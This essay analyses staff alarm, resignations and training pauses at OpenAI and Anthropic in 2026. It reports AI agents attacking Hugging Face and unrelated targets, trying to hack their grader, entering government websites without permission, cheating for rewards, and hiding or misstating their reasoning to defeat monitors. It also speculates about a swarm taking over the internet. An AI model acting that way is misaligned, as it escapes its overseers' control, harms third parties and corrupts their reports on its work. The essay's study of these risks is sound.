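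Pachocki also wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Jacob Coxon also used the verb "internalize" when he resigned from Anthropic two days later. In his post, he gave two explanations for why people keep building something they think could kill everyone. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel obliged to build the technology first.

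In its one-line summary of Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Semafor described the whole industry as failing to internalise the stakes. If Coxon's distinction between labs is right, making staff feel the danger more vividly might change OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where staff already feel it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon left the industry. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic; he shared Coxon's fears but disagreed with him about whether the race excused taking part.

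In a reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley used numbers to argue that Anthropic should keep developing AI. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, even though a one-in-five chance of disaster is terrifying.

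The calculation leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to stop. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and Anthropic's stopping would cause such a slowdown with probability *q*. Stopping is the better choice when 0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) is more than 0.8, which requires *q* to be above 57%. But if Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, the chance of a good outcome if it continues is 60% rather than 80%, and any chance of persuading them is enough to justify stopping. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on a lab's belief that it is more careful than its competitors, which its staff are badly placed to judge.

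### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which supports his account.

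The attack on Hugging Face also worried Amodei. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

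Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to cheat or deceive in ways that anyone could study. Now they can, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way;
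- democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. The other two steps depend on other people.

### Publishing a trade secret

Alarm also changed what OpenAI was willing to publish. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released some of the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

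Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, so it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower figure is better. Pachocki argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict, so perplexity tracks the underlying progress.

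A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than counting computing power, because labs are learning to get more from the same chips (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity could still miss much of a model's improvement, because companies also train models by trial and error after teaching them to predict text, and this can make a model better at hacking without making it better at prediction.

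Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. MIRI had made the opposite choice in 2018, when it kept its research private. Disclosing the figures is modest evidence of OpenAI's sincerity because the company gave up some secrecy, though it did not slow any research.

### Doubts about unreleased models

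Two days later, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

The sources worried about two technical problems. Models that learn by trial and error are getting better at winning rewards by cheating. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which defeats monitors that rely on reading that reasoning. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

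Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 employees Trask counted at the two companies, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. Her report shows that the debate is real, but not how many people are on each side.

Keeping a model inside the company may also be the wrong remedy. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a lab stops selling its best model but uses it to design the next one, it protects the public from misuse, but its research continues as fast as before and becomes harder for outsiders to observe.

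### What Anthropic changed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

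Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. It had already paused model launches and begun working with embedded evaluators.

RogerDearnaley, summarising the essay, wrote that Anthropic was moving "a significant number of researchers" from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could be the most important change for the direction of research, but "significant" might mean twenty people or two hundred. The effect would also depend on who moved, since an expert in training efficiency may need months to become useful on a safety team.

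### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted earlier and more often:

- In August it paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two grounds, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.
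- For Astra it began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).
- In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission.
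- On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- In November it brought in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It also said that it now monitored all internal uses of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The alignment evaluation may be the most telling item because it comes before the company uses the model internally. Labs have long tested models before selling them, but this earlier test protects the company from its own model and can delay researchers who want to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the same order: containment during research, alignment tests for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

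OpenAI still launched Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause. A company can stop training its next model while it finishes and sells the current one. OpenAI announced another pause in September, so the August pause had presumably ended by then or had covered different models.

OpenAI's political positions changed too. Lehane, its head of global affairs, endorsed four California bills, including some the company had previously declined to support, and credited "the recent jump in capabilities". He also wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, whereas the New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in that state. On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The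 proposal commits OpenAI to very little until other companies or a government adopt it.

### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their median estimates, which come with wide uncertainty.

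| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

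The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues. If Anthropic's researchers find better methods during the six weeks, the model they start in January will be better than the one they would have started in November and will make up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so every round of research begins with an older assistant.

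Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. His group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate helps its argument, but the group also gave Anthropic credit for the 14-day wait.

If the estimate is roughly right, the delay may also set a company back less than Amodei suggests. A company whose research falls only days behind has not lost half of a three-month lead, although its next product might still reach customers six weeks late. If the delay does give up much of the lead in building more capable AI, it probably also postpones that AI's capabilities by more than a trivial amount.

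Postponing capabilities was not Anthropic's main aim, however. If six weeks of work makes its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day. The fairest test would be to compare the company's security and alignment in January with those in November. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that.

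Some readers doubted the pause was real. One asked StanislavKrym whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for their later training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle this by checking whether the company had planned the gap before anyone proposed a delay.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind these measures, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts good practices, and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence also induces others to race there, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei must believe that careful management can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify the strategy, but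 that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland's group also disagrees with Amodei on this point. It expects making the risk very small to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably to require an international agreement.

As part of his strategy, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but warns that candidates know Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice to please the interviewer. Rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about safety. A company could still improve its safety work this way even if the candidates' convictions were partly feigned.

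### What else could explain the changes

Security incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's decisions better than staff alarm does. OpenAI paused training in August after one incident and again in September after disclosing others. Coxon resigned three weeks after the August pause, so the resignation cannot have caused it. Anthropic's staff signed the open letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI, whose model had attacked another company, was the first of the two to pause training. With only two companies to compare, this evidence is suggestive at best.

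Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an incident, since Amodei denied that one prompted it. But two months earlier, he had cited OpenAI's incident as a reason to slow down. Fear alone can't explain why Anthropic acted in November either, because by Coxon's account its staff already understood the stakes. The change was in the evidence of faster progress and of agents out of control. Long-standing worry may have made the company readier to treat another company's accident as a warning, and so influenced the decision without determining its timing.

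The government pushed companies both to slow down and to keep going. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives met the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't. Companies that expect regulation may also slow down voluntarily in the hope of milder rules. One LessWrong reader noticed that Anthropic's six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress took its seats.

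Public opinion is hard to separate from staff opinion because staff warnings went viral. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at an all-hands meeting the week Coxon resigned. Siddiqui lists the viral warnings, the resignations and the security disclosures together as the background. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training frees chips for customers, so pausing then would have hurt the company less than usual.

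Anthropic's stock market listing could have made announcing a delay either easier or harder. Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when the news could no longer put off buyers in the offering. But he could also have said nothing, and a newly listed company has reason not to tell investors that its next product will be late. Some investors may see a careful company as a safer purchase, in which case the announcement would have done the company little harm.

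### Who can stop a launch

The delay of GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that staff concern changed a decision. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes it more useful but also more likely to do things nobody has authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

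OpenAI's safety staff were also worried before the GPT-4o launch in 2024, but the company released the model on schedule. By September 2026, OpenAI had been through a public accident and had a formal evaluation that a model could fail, and its chief scientist had said publicly that nobody should be scaling at full speed. Jain and Pachocki had both signed the open letter, so some of the alarmed people held senior posts.

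Most employees have no such power. Several who spoke to Mills thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and some feared executives would put profit before safety. Executives publicly warn of disaster, but employees may judge them by whether training continues. Employees who work with unreleased models every day may also see things that executives only read about. Hubinger is in a similarly awkward position. He runs alignment science at Anthropic under a chief executive who shares many of his fears, yet he does not think the company is clearly on track to align superintelligence.

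Embedded evaluators won't close this gap by themselves. In Amodei's plan, they verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. He wants a law that lets the government block the training or release of a dangerous model.
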